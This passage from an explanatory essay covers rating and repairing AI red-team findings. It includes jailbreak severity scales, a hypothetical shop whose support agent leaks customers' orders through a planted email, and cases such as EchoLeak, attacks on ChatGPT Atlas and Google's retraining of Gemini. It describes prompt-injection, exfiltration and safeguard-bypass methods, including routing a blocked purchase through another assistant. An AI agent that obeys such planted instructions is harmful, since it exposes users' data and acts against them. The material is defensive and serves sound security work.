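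Severity scores don't usually give so much weight to the lack of a mitigation. CVSS version 3.1 has a similar optional adjustment, but an official fix lowers a score by only 5%. A jailbreak rater can raise a finding by one level or more because it has no known mitigation. That seems right for language models, which can rarely be patched quickly. A red team that doesn't report possible mitigations therefore leaves out some of the evidence for the score.

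### The same vulnerability in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which many Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could get a program to log a specially written line of text, which made the program fetch and run the attacker's code. The vulnerability became public in December 2021 and affected a huge number of systems.

In the hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and has it find Log4Shell in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find it at the time, so the capability gain is large and the rater continues to the other axes. If the technique could find only this vulnerability, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower the total. But the rater could still raise the level, because one of the listed reasons for doing so is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

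Now suppose a jailbroken present-day model does exactly the same thing and finds Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero because every scanner detects the vulnerability and anyone can read about it, so the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

Log4Shell has had the maximum CVSS base score, 10.0, since 2021. That makes sense, because a server that still runs the old software is as exposed as ever. CVSS measures how bad a vulnerability is for a server, which is what an administrator wants to know, while a model developer's score measures how much its model has helped the attacker.

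CJS scores therefore go out of date. A jailbreak that is serious in June may be informational by December, once other models can do the same work. Anyone who uses a score to set a deadline would need to record the scoring date and the tools the raters used for comparison.

### Why the baseline decides the dispute

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have a capability gain of zero or close to it. A score of zero would make it CJS-0, the same level as a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell today. The government had treated the same finding as grounds for controls that shut the model down. A rater who accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models never considers the technique's breadth or ease of use, so the disagreement can't come from either of those.

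Much depends on that comparison, which Anthropic ran on its own model while under commercial pressure to get the model back on sale. Anthropic lists the models it used, so other people can repeat the test, but it doesn't give the prompts or the success rates. Recognising a vulnerability in a short piece of code it has been given is much easier for a model than finding the vulnerability in a large program. If the weaker models had more help, or needed many more attempts, the capability gain would be above zero.

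Amazon's report also includes only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers happened to look for, so it doesn't establish the limit of what the technique could find. Anthropic may well have checked this, since it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and it says the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities. It also says that CAISI's researchers agree its safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it concerns the safeguards in general more than the severity of this jailbreak.

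Anthropic's two posts also seem somewhat in tension. In June, Anthropic described the work in Amazon's report as routine and defensive. In July, it put exploit development in a category called high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's filters should block, and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Amazon's researchers got one exploit demonstration. It may have been too basic for the category to apply, and Haiku 4.5's ability to write it supports this. But by Anthropic's own list, the demonstration looks like more than an intrusion into the safety margin.

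Independent testing supports part of Anthropic's case. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, measured the cost of breaking the safeguards of four models. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that finding one, if it exists, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone.

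This is good evidence that Fable 5 was among the better-protected models. It doesn't show whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious, because that jailbreak was narrow and the testers were looking for universal ones. They found none within a fixed budget, but might have found one with a larger budget. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by one of the researchers behind such tests, mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The article calls Amazon's finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" but warns that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous.

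Capability gain is measured against what attackers can already do, so the cheap attack on Grok 4.5 could affect how jailbreaks of other models are scored. If anyone can get help with hacking from a poorly protected model for $24, a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds less and scores lower. That fairly describes the attacker's options, but it also means that one careless developer can lower the severity of jailbreaks of other companies' models. If each company then gives its own findings less attention, protection across the industry could get worse while the scores stay low.

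Not every scale has a baseline of this kind. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that depends mainly on how widely a jailbreak works:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × retargetability + 0.3 × fidelity)

Each term is a share between 0 and 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works for 2 of 3 harmful subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%, which gives a score of 6.95. This score rises as a jailbreak works on more models, whereas on the CJS scale a jailbreak is less severe if many other models can produce the same output. Both approaches are defensible, since a bug-bounty programme that pays for techniques may care most about reach, while a government deciding whether to restrict one model should care about what that model adds beyond what others can already do.

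### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but reports no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. Raters give four scores from 0 to 3, grouped under severity and likelihood. The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical.

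| Forum's score | Nearest axis in Anthropic's draft | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Attacks comparable to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Breadth | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
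| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

Tom's Hardware illustrates the baseline with an attack that floods a website with traffic. People can already buy such attacks on the black market, so a jailbreak that gets a model to carry one out gives the attacker nothing new. The score would rise if the model's attack were better than the ones for sale.

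The Forum's framework gives capability gain even more influence by letting it set both a minimum and a maximum for the rating. The maximum should fix a weakness in the July draft. When raters add four scores, a jailbreak with a very small capability gain can still collect points for being broad, easy to use and public, and Anthropic's floor rule then prevents anyone from lowering its level.

The Forum also stresses that a zero means the developer should deal with the jailbreak through ordinary measures, such as the platform's usage policies and standard security ratings, not that the jailbreak is harmless. Anthropic's word "informational" could more easily lead someone to close the report.

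The Forum is taking comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it for real decisions in the meantime. It also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. An important question is whether two raters working separately give the same jailbreak the same score. If Anthropic and the government had both used this framework in June, they could still have disagreed about capability gain, but they would have known that this was what they disagreed about.

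### A severity level for the shop's leak

Neither scale is useful to the shop, because both rate how much a jailbroken model helps someone who wants to carry out cyberattacks. The planted email uses the agent's existing access to take a stranger's order history. It doesn't teach its sender anything about hacking or produce an exploit, so a rater who applied the CJS draft would find no capability gain and stop at CJS-0, even though the shop is handing out its customers' home addresses.

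Microsoft's approach suits the shop better. Kumari reports in *Explained* (2026) that the company says people should judge an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The leak involves both of these consequences, because the agent reads records that the sender has no right to see and then sends them out without anyone's approval.

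The shop could turn this principle into three levels. The highest would cover cases where an outsider obtains someone else's data or makes the agent spend money, without any action by a customer or employee. The middle level would cover the same results when they depend on a person's mistake, such as an employee approving a suspicious email. The lowest would cover unwanted text that goes only to the person who asked for it. This scale is hypothetical, like the shop, but simple enough that two people should usually agree on a finding's level.

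On this scale, the leak is at the highest level. If the shop's agent had no tools and could only write replies, the same planted instruction would be at the lowest level. The 35% success rate doesn't change the level, since the sender can try again for free, but it can help the shop choose between two findings at the same level.

The severity level then has to trigger action. For the leak, the shop could require an interim block on the same day, ask the orders team to put other work aside, and inform whoever is responsible for customers' data. That person would also want someone to search the agent's logs for earlier emails of this kind. The red team used a fictitious customer, but a real attacker may have found the same weakness first, in which case the shop might have a legal duty to notify a regulator and the affected customers.

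OWASP is developing a more detailed option for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It combines a CVSS score with ratings of features such as an agent's autonomy and tool use. These features matter for the leak because an agent that couldn't send email on its own wouldn't have caused it. But the shop would still have to decide first whether the CVSS score is 3.7, 5.9 or 7.5, so the AIVSS score would look more exact than the three levels without being more reliable.

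The shop should rate the leak again whenever the system around the model changes. If the orders team restricts the lookup to the verified customer's own orders, the planted email can no longer expose a stranger's records through it. The severity would fall even if the model followed the email's instruction as often as before.

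## The available fixes and who can make them

The shop could respond to the leak by restricting the order lookup, rewording the system prompt, adding a runtime check to the email tool, or watching the logs and reacting when something goes wrong. Retraining the model would be up to the model developer. A manager could also take the agent offline, or accept the risk and leave it running.

The table compares these six responses. The delays are rough estimates for a small deployer.

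| Response | Who can do it | Typical delay | What it stops | What it can break | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Only the model developer | Weeks to months, on the developer's timetable | Many attacks like those in the training data | The model may ignore or refuse legitimate requests | Until attackers find new techniques |
| Change the system prompt | The deployer | Hours to days | Some attempts, depending on the model and the wording | Useful behaviour that the new instruction also forbids | Until someone edits the prompt or switches models |
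| Redesign the application or remove a permission | Whoever runs the application's code | Days to months | The harmful action, however the attacker words the request | Features that relied on the permission | Until someone restores the permission or adds a tool |
| Add a runtime check | The deployer, often with a vendor's product | Hours to weeks | A filter stops attacks it recognises; an action rule stops calls it forbids | Legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks (false positives) | A filter, until attackers find wording it misses; a rule, until the tools change |
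| Monitor and respond | The deployer's security team | Days to set up, then minutes to days per incident | Repeat attacks, but usually not the first one | Little in the product, but it takes staff time | As long as someone acts on the alerts |
| Withdraw the feature or accept the risk | The manager responsible for the product | Hours | Withdrawal stops every attack on the feature; acceptance stops none | Withdrawal removes the feature for everyone | Until the manager reviews the decision |

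A deployer can make many fixes without the model developer. The defences Natanzi and Tang list for the tool-use stage include minimal privileges, narrowly defined tools, human approval and transaction logs. The shop could put all four in place itself.

A developer can also withdraw features for only some users. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off ChatGPT tools an attacker could use to steal data. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026), browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The customer's administrators decide who works in this mode and which apps those people can still use. Those users presumably can't see anything published since the pages were cached, which may be acceptable for someone who handles sensitive files.

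At the same time, OpenAI added "Elevated Risk" labels to features it leaves available. Each label explains what changes when someone enables the feature and what risks come with it, and OpenAI plans to remove the label once safeguards have improved enough. OpenAI is in effect accepting a risk and setting a condition for revisiting it. If the shop kept the agent running unchanged, it would need something similar, such as a named manager and a review date.

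### Tracing a finding to its cause

The red team and the engineers can choose between these responses by asking which single change would make the attack harmless even if the model still obeyed it. They assume the model obeys because nobody can guarantee that it will refuse. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, advises assuming that a model that receives untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in its input.

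OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a related method from conventional security called source-sink analysis. The source is the attacker's way of influencing the system, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack needs both. At the shop, the source is the support inbox and the sink is the email tool, while the order lookup supplies data worth stealing. The leak therefore depends on untrusted email, access to all orders and a free choice of recipient. Removing any one of these would stop the red team's email, but attackers could get around some of these changes much more easily than others.

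The shop can't do much about the untrusted email, since the agent exists to read it. The shop could accept messages only from logged-in customers, which would keep out casual attackers, but anyone can open an account.

Restricting the order lookup is more promising. If it returns only the verified customer's orders, the model can't retrieve anyone else's, even if it follows the planted instruction. This works only if the shop's own code identifies the customer. If the model supplies the name, the attacker can tell it which name to supply. The sender line of an email isn't enough either, because senders can forge it.

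Restricting the recipient stops the attack that the red team tested but leaves an obvious variant open. If the agent can write only to the customer who opened the ticket, it can't send data to the outside address in the red team's email. But an attacker with a customer account could open a ticket and plant an instruction to include someone else's orders in the reply. The agent would then send the stolen data to an approved recipient.

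The lookup should therefore come first. The recipient limit is still worth adding because it helps if the identity check fails. If someone forges a customer's address, a reply that can go only to the address on file reaches the real customer.

Neither change affects the refund tool, which needs its own fix. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a human support worker who can grant refunds and whom some customers will try to deceive. Employers expect the deception to succeed occasionally, so they use software to limit how much one worker can give away. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent as on a human in that job. For the shop, this could mean a refund limit per order that the agent can't exceed, even if an email contains instructions to do so.

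Some findings can't be fixed by changing permissions in the surrounding application. If a jailbroken model writes working attack code for the person who asked, the text itself is harmful. The remaining options are mostly retraining, a filter or withdrawal. Anthropic faced this choice with Fable 5 and responded with a new filter.

### Repairs inside the model

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed public account of how Google retrained a model against prompt injection. The researchers began with a version of Gemini 2.0 that had no defences against these attacks. They built automated attackers that wrote hostile text for emails and calendar invitations. An attack succeeded if the model called a function that sent the user's private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. In every setting,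 at least one of the three attack methods produced a text that worked on over 70% of test cases. Producing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

The team then made training data for Gemini 2.5. It generated varied conversations in which a model uses tools and has access to private information, and inserted attacks that had worked. It paired each conversation with a response in which the model ignores the attack and does what the user asked. To get these responses, the team added a warning to the prompt and kept only the answers that passed a check. The training may therefore have partly taught the model to behave as if the warning were always there. Google fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

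The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The researchers then let the attackers write new text against the new model. The table gives the success rates of attacks that tried to steal a passport number. TAP and Actor-Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search assembles strings of random-looking tokens.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
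|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The simple average of the six rates fell from about 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches this difference in percentage points. The average overstates the protection because an attacker can pick the method that works best, and for the calendar tool that method still succeeded almost every time.

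The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in other ways. The researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made it easier to attack in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. If so, the training achieved more than the table suggests.

Google found no noticeable loss of ability elsewhere. The retrained model scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences, which put it level with other leading models. That score is reassuring about general quality, but it might not reveal a narrower problem, such as the model ignoring legitimate instructions in a colleague's email.

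On the calendar task, adding a warning to the prompt worked better than retraining and took much less work. The researchers placed the warning after the untrusted text and told the model not to expose the user's private information. TAP then succeeded against the older Gemini 2.0 only 10.8% of the time, even when the attacker could adapt to the warning. When the retrained model was given the warning, the rate was 6.2%. Three other defences that altered the prompt had made little difference in an earlier test. One of them explained prompt injection to the model and gave examples, but before the untrusted text, and the researchers think the position mattered a lot.

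The shop can add this warning to its prompt right away, but must word it carefully because the agent's job includes sending customers their own order details. The researchers suspect that the warning may work less well against attacks with several steps than in their simple test, where the attacker wants one extra function call. The shop should try it, but 6.2% is still too high for an inbox that accepts unlimited attempts.

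Google says that training won't make the model immune to attacks. Nobody can list every possible attack, so the protection against unknown ones can't be measured. Shi and colleagues call adversarial training necessary but insufficient and recommend further defences in the system around the model.

OpenAI used a similar method on Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained with reinforcement learning. It could test a draft attack in a simulator before settling on it, and read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, a record that outside attackers never see. It found attacks that OpenAI's human red team had missed. In one, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, and the agent reads a hostile email in the user's inbox and sends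 the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI trained the agent on the new attacks, gave the new model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. The company expects to work on prompt injection for years and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

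### Repairs around the model

By March 2026 OpenAI was focusing more on limiting the damage from successful attacks. It had found that the most effective attacks resembled the tricks people use on each other, with a plausible story and a false claim of authority. One that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in 50% of tests. According to OpenAI, filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious usually miss such attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without helpful context.

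One of OpenAI's countermeasures is Safe Url, which looks for cases where the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. The same check covers navigation in Atlas. OpenAI says this check stops the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, but doesn't ensure that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

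Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* covers later research on Atlas, which the security firm Zenity presented in August 2026. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden text on the sign-up page got the agent to message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. The agent acted through an account the user was already logged in to, so a narrow check on leaks through web addresses wouldn't necessarily apply.

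In a second test, OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing an Amazon purchase. The researchers then had the agent ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. The safeguards left another route to the harmful result open, much as the recipient limit would at the shop.

Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, so some of the tests may predate the December update. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas again earlier in the year. Zenity found more than 20 problems across browser products from five companies and considered Atlas the best protected of them, which suggests that OpenAI's repairs helped even though the attacks got through.

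Microsoft fixed EchoLeak almost entirely in the application. EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. The security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal internal data by sending the employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow its instructions to put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's software would then send that information to the attacker by trying to load the image. The employee didn't have to click on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's CVSS score as 9.3 (critical).

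The EchoLeak attack got past three defenses Microsoft already had: a filter for prompt injections, a step that removed outside links from answers, and a list of domains from which images could load. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft began partial repairs in the spring and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May. The public advisory followed on 11 June. The repair took about four months, even though Microsoft controlled every part of the product.

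According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft changed Copilot to remove embedded images and the type of link used in the attack from outside content. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though users then lose some relevant information. None of these changes requires the model to get better at recognising hostile instructions.

Microsoft said that it knew of no attacks using the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. Customers also couldn't have sped up the repair. The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, tags the flaw "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning that the software runs only on the vendor's servers. Microsoft has handled later Copilot flaws the same way. Its *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* tells users that the company has already fixed the problem and that they don't need to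 act.

Throughout those four months, customers could protect themselves in one way, by limiting the data that Copilot could reach. Microsoft (2025) explains that customers can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. A company that had done this before anyone knew of EchoLeak would have had less data at risk.

The same post, from July 2025, describes prompt injection as an inherent risk of current models. Microsoft assumes that some attacks will get through and tries to design its products so that those attacks do no harm. For example, after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported another leak through images, Microsoft blocked that way of sending data out and then looked for related ones, such as certain untrusted links. Where it can't detect or block a harmful result reliably enough, it asks the user for approval. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for instance,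 but a person has to send it.

### Fixing the system or the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues reviewed more than 80 red-team operations, which covered over 100 Microsoft products by October 2024, and found that attackers often do best by combining simple techniques against several parts of a system. In one operation, the team used prompt injections to find the names of internal functions, got the model to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data. Better training might have stopped some of these steps, but restricting what the generated code could do would have too.

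Some flaws in AI products have nothing to do with the model. The team tested a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program. An attacker could have reached internal resources by uploading a specially made video file. The engineers updated FFmpeg to remove the flaw and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which limits what an attacker could do with any flaw found later.

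Other findings are better addressed in the model itself. When the team wrote harmful requests as text on top of an image, a model that reads images often complied, although it usually refused the same requests in ordinary text. The paper attributes this to insufficient safety training. Each deployer could build its own scanner to check images for text before passing them on, but the developer could improve the model for all of them at once.

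According to the paper, good defences will probably need fixes at both levels. It recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, because a fix can introduce new risks. The aim is to make an attack cost more than it could earn. These lessons come from one company's experience, and the paper has no measurements comparing the different kinds of fix, but they are consistent with the published repairs. After Gemini was retrained, one attack method still worked 94.6% of the time, while Microsoft could close the EchoLeak route without solving prompt injection.

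Microsoft also has its red team identify risks and leaves the repairs to its product teams, which have the staff and budget to develop them. The same company often owns both the model and the application, so a finding about either can reach someone able to change it. The shop doesn't have this advantage.

### Whether runtime checks only treat symptoms

Many security engineers would object to answering the leak with a runtime check. Shi and colleagues argue that new attacks can bypass an external filter, and that the filter doesn't fix the root cause, which is that the model confuses instructions with data. EchoLeak, for example, got past Microsoft's filter just by phrasing the email as an ordinary request to a colleague.

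The shop could reply that it has no access to that cause. Waiting for a better model could leave customers' orders exposed indefinitely, since even Google, which could change both its model and the training data, didn't eliminate the confusion.

Some filters also take very little effort to adopt. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) began switching on a feature for customers on certain plans of its email security service. The feature detects messages containing instructions aimed at AI assistants, and the service quarantines those detected with the highest confidence. A shop on one of these plans would get some protection without writing any code, though relying on it alone would be unwise.

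The objection is also much weaker against action rules than against filters. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A filter can misclassify a cleverly written hostile email, but a rule that blocks outgoing mail to unknown addresses applies whatever the email says. The guarantee covers only what the rule forbids, as the example of the attacker with a customer account shows.

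The model's confusion and the missing check in the lookup both contribute to the leak. The shop owns the lookup, so its orders team can fix that cause by adding the check.

The objection is right that a virtual patch, a runtime rule that blocks exploitation without fixing the flaw, can make the real repair seem less urgent. If the shop holds the agent's outgoing emails for approval, the leak stops and the orders team may turn to other work. But the lookup would still return every customer's records to the next tool connected to it, and the hold on the agent's email wouldn't cover that tool. The finding should therefore stay open until the lookup rejects the red team's direct call.

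## Why a report without a fix moves the work to the security team

If the shop's red team had handed over only the planted email and a transcript of one leak, the report would probably have gone to the shop's security team, because it named no other owner. The security team would then have had to do all the work needed to get from the transcript to a fix.

The security team first has to reproduce the leak, which takes a test copy of the agent and repeated runs. Then it has to find the cause, and someone has to think of calling the order lookup directly.

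Then the security team has to find an owner for the repair. The lookup belongs to the orders team, the email tool to the support-software team and the model to another company, and each could plausibly reply that the fault is in someone else's part. Once an owner accepts the problem, somebody has to design a fix, estimate which legitimate requests it would break, and test it against the attack and ordinary tickets. Finally, somebody has to record the remaining risk, for example that the model still follows planted instructions, and get a manager to accept it.

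How many of these tasks remain depends on the report, as the weak and strong write-ups of the leak showed. *From Findings to Fixes* (2026), by SpecterOps, a firm that sells red teaming, similarly distinguishes surface-level findings from root-cause findings, and it counts remediation guidance as part of a complete finding.

### Why the recipient pays more for the same work

When the test ends, the red team still has its set-up and remembers which wordings failed, so it can run another test in a few minutes. The security team has to reconstruct both from the report, perhaps weeks later.

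Some of the missing information isn't in the transcript. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that the kind of risk named in a red team's instructions affects the harms the team brings out about as much as the choice of model does. The paper concludes that a success rate reported without those instructions is "uninterpretable".

Security teams are often held back more by a lack of access than by a lack of information. They can usually investigate an AI product, but they may control neither the model nor the application's code. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. One tester said his team could break into the back end of a weather-prediction system and pause the sensors that fed it. He said the defenders "had no means to remediate it" because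 the flaw was in the architecture. This is one person's account, but it illustrates how a team could receive a finding and be unable to act on it.

Late red teaming makes the security team's work harder. In most of the interviews, red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release. Ren and colleagues report that findings then met resistance because they could require expensive rework. A security team has a weak case for such rework if it can't yet name the cause.

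### A worked example with invented hours

If a report has 30 findings and each takes the recipients 16 hours to deal with, the total is 480 hours, or twelve weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. The table splits the 16 hours among the tasks and shows what happens as the red team supplies more. All the figures are invented.

| Task | Transcript only | With reproduction steps | With steps and cause | With steps, cause and a draft rule |
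|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the behaviour | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Find the cause | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Find an owner | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Design a fix | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Estimate side effects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test the fix | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Record the remaining risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Hours per finding** | **16** | **13** | **10** | **8** |
| **Hours for 30 findings** | **480** | **390** | **300** | **240** |

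The last column still includes time for the recipients to reproduce each finding and confirm its cause, because they should check what the report claims. If the red team spends three more hours on each finding, that adds 90 hours, and the two sides together spend 330 hours instead of 480. The extra work would cancel out the time saved only if it took the red team eight hours per finding, which seems unlikely for people who have just carried out the attack.

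A better report doesn't shorten the three tasks that follow designing the fix, which may take longer than the table assumes. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that the parts of a repair that take a lot of work are working out what else a change will affect, avoiding new faults, applying the change to older versions, and scheduling releases. It offers this as a claim for others to test. If side effects and testing took ten hours per finding instead of four, the better report would still save 240 hours, but out of a total of 660, so the saving would fall from half to about 36%.

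### What the penetration-test data show

The largest body of data on whether companies fix such findings comes from penetration tests, or pentests, in which hired testers look for exploitable flaws within an agreed scope. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 pentests that the company Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. It also includes a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners.

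Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and LLM applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all pentests. Organisations had resolved only 38% of those high-risk findings, up from 21% a year earlier but the lowest rate for any type of test.

Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) measures how quickly organisations fix findings by half-life, the number of days an organisation takes to fix 50% of its findings, counting those still open. This is a better measure than the average time to a fix, which leaves out unfixed findings. A team that fixes five easy findings in a day and ignores 35 others has an average of one day, but it hasn't reached its half-life. For high-risk findings of all kinds, the half-life was 10 days among the fastest tenth of organisations and 249 days among the slowest tenth.

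The survey suggests that managers may not notice when repairs are slow. Among top executives, 57% said their organisation consistently meets its deadlines for fixing findings, but only 15% of practitioners said the same. The two groups may work for different companies, which could explain part of the difference. But the test data fit the practitioners' answers better. According to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, while many aim for seven.

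The study also reports that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but this figure is not comparable with the 38%. The 86% describes organisations, each measured on its own findings, while the 38% describes findings from one type of test. These two kinds of figure can differ widely even for the same data. If nine companies each fix nine of their ten findings and a tenth fixes 10 of 200, the typical company has fixed 90%, but only 31% of all the findings are closed.

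The study's overall rate of 52% isn't a good comparison either, because it covers findings of every severity. The previous year's data offer a fairer one. In Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), companies had fixed 21% of serious findings in generative-AI applications and 69% of serious findings overall. Some of this gap may exist because companies began testing LLM applications recently, so their findings have had less time to get fixed. More time could also explain part of the rise to 38%.

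Cobalt sells pentests, and its customers aren't a random sample of companies. Cyentia analyzed the data independently, which makes the counts more reliable but doesn't make the sample more representative.

The data also don't show that missing guidance causes the low rate, because the study doesn't compare reports that propose fixes with reports that don't. The fastest and slowest organisations started with about the same share of high-risk findings, and all of them got their reports from Cobalt, presumably in a similar format. The 25-fold difference in speed must then come largely from what happens inside the organisations rather than from the reports.

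In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, gives another explanation. He blames flaws inside the models, which security staff often can't fix. This is an opinion, and his company sells the remedy he proposes, continuous pentesting. If he is right, explaining the flaw more fully wouldn't be enough. A red-team report would have to identify something the security team can change, such as the model's access to data, which Ollmann suggests cutting off.

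### When more findings arrive than anyone can handle

In ordinary software, how a vulnerability is reported can greatly affect whether it gets fixed. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared programmes that report vulnerabilities. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of them. Programmes that selected their reports carefully had 58% to 94% fixed. OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source code as part of the projects' own workflow, reached 71% within 90 days.

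In this comparison, maintainers had fixed 25% of Anthropic's own reports that an outside firm reviewed first and 5% of those that went to them directly. The review may not explain the difference, because Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their findings.

Poor reports can take up a team's time even when they lead to no fixes. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how the share of correct security reports sent to curl, a widely used networking tool, fell from a long-term rate of 15% to 5% in 2025, as people submitted large numbers of faulty AI-generated ones. In early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. Their quality has since improved, but the maintainers now spend several hours a day on good reports, because each real flaw still needs someone's attention.

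*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which a tool that multiplies findings can increase overload unless repair capacity also grows. It suggests measuring success by, among other things, how many confirmed findings an organisation has fixed and how much it has shortened its exposure. By those measures, 30 transcripts in a security team's queue would not yet count as progress.

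More findings don't inevitably overload the team that has to fix them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined software vendors with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which helped them find many more flaws in their own products. They didn't become slower than other vendors at fixing flaws that outsiders reported, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the data cover only flaws that the vendors have fixed and disclosed, so they wouldn't show a growing backlog of unfixed ones. These vendors also control the code they need to fix, which a deployer's security team often doesn't.

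### Whether testers should prescribe the fix

There is a reasonable case for keeping testers out of the repair, because they see the system from outside and the owner may know something that makes the obvious fix a bad one.

Suppose the shop accepts gift returns. A gift recipient writes in with the order number from the packing slip, and the agent looks up an order that someone else placed. The red team proposed limiting the lookup to the verified customer's own orders, which would stop the leak but make every gift return fail. The testers never saw a gift ticket, but the orders team handles them every day.

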